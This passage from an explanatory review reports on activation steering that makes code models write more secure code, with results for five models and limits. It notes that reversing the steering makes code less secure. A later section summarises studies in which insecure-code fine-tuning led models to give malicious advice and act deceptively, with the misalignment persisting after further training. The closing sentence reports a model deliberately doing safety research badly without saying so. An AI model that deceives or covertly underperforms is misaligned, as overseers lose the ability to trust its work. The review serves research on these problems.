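2. It scales the repair vectors to the same length. Otherwise a few types of repair would dominate, because the longest vectors averaged 14 to 22 times the length of the shortest.
3. It looks for a single direction that most of the repair vectors roughly share.
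4. While the model writes new code, it adds a small step in that direction to the activations at one layer of the model.

The last step is h′ = h + ασv, where h is the original activation, v is the shared direction with length 1, σ is the typical spread of the model's activations, and α sets the strength. The main results use α = 1.

The group tested five models with about 7 to 16 billion parameters and collected 6,000 programs from each with and without steering. A program counted as valid if it parsed or compiled and contained the required operations.

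| Model | Secure | Valid | Both secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% → 77.1% | 72.7% → 69.5% | 47.5% → 57.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3% → 56.7% | 37.9% → 39.3% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% → 67.0% | 74.7% → 72.0% | 44.8% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2% → 69.5% | 73.8% → 72.2% | 50.6% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% → 68.7% | 89.1% → 86.9% | 55.8% → 60.9% |

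The gains of 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points are for security alone. The share of programs that were both secure and valid rose by only 2.32 to 9.67 points, and validity fell in four of the five models. Among valid programs, the share that were secure rose from 65% to 82% (57.2/69.5) with Llama and from 69% to 73% with Qwen2.5-Coder. The study did not run functional tests, so valid programs may still give wrong results. Doubling the steering strength lowered the share of programs that were both secure and valid in four models.

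The results for unseen flaws are better than those of most other remedies. When the group left a type of misuse out of the pairs and then tested the model on it, security still rose by 3.87 to 13.20 points, so the direction must capture something more general than ten separate corrections. But all ten types involve cryptographic libraries, and most of the fixes replace one value or function with another. Generalizing to a missing binding in a protocol would be a much bigger step.

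The labels also cover only the decision under test. In the encryption-mode test, a program that uses CBC is labelled secure because the alternative is ECB, even if the program has no authentication. The share of programs that are actually secure is probably lower than the table suggests, with or without steering.

Steering is easy to turn off, and the original habit then returns. Subtracting the same step instead of adding it made all five models write less secure code. This is good evidence that the direction affects security, but someone with access to a model's activations could also use the method to make its code less secure.

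### Wider effects of training on insecure code

Insecure code in fine-tuning data can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the original finding by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or expressed harmful preferences in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

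Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the data presented as educational. This suggests that the flaws alone don't cause the effect, and that it depends on giving insecure code to someone who did not ask for it.

Later studies have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that insecure-code training made GPT-4o worse on all six tests, with the largest change on deception (23.1 percentage points). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed the effect consistently, mostly at the largest sizes.

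Further training can hide the problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained first on insecure code and then on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second stage greatly reduced bad behaviour on the standard questions, but some of it returned at a low rate when prompts resembled the original coding data.

These studies are a reason to be careful about how security training presents insecure examples. Pairs that mark the flawed version as the one to avoid should be safer than data that presents it as a good answer, although the studies did not test such pairs. They also do not show that the insecure code scattered through public collections makes models malicious, because insecure examples are far less concentrated there than in fine-tuning data made up only of insecure answers.

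An inherited flaw also differs from deliberately worse work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports such work in a different setting, where GPT-6 Astra deliberately did some safety research badly without saying so.
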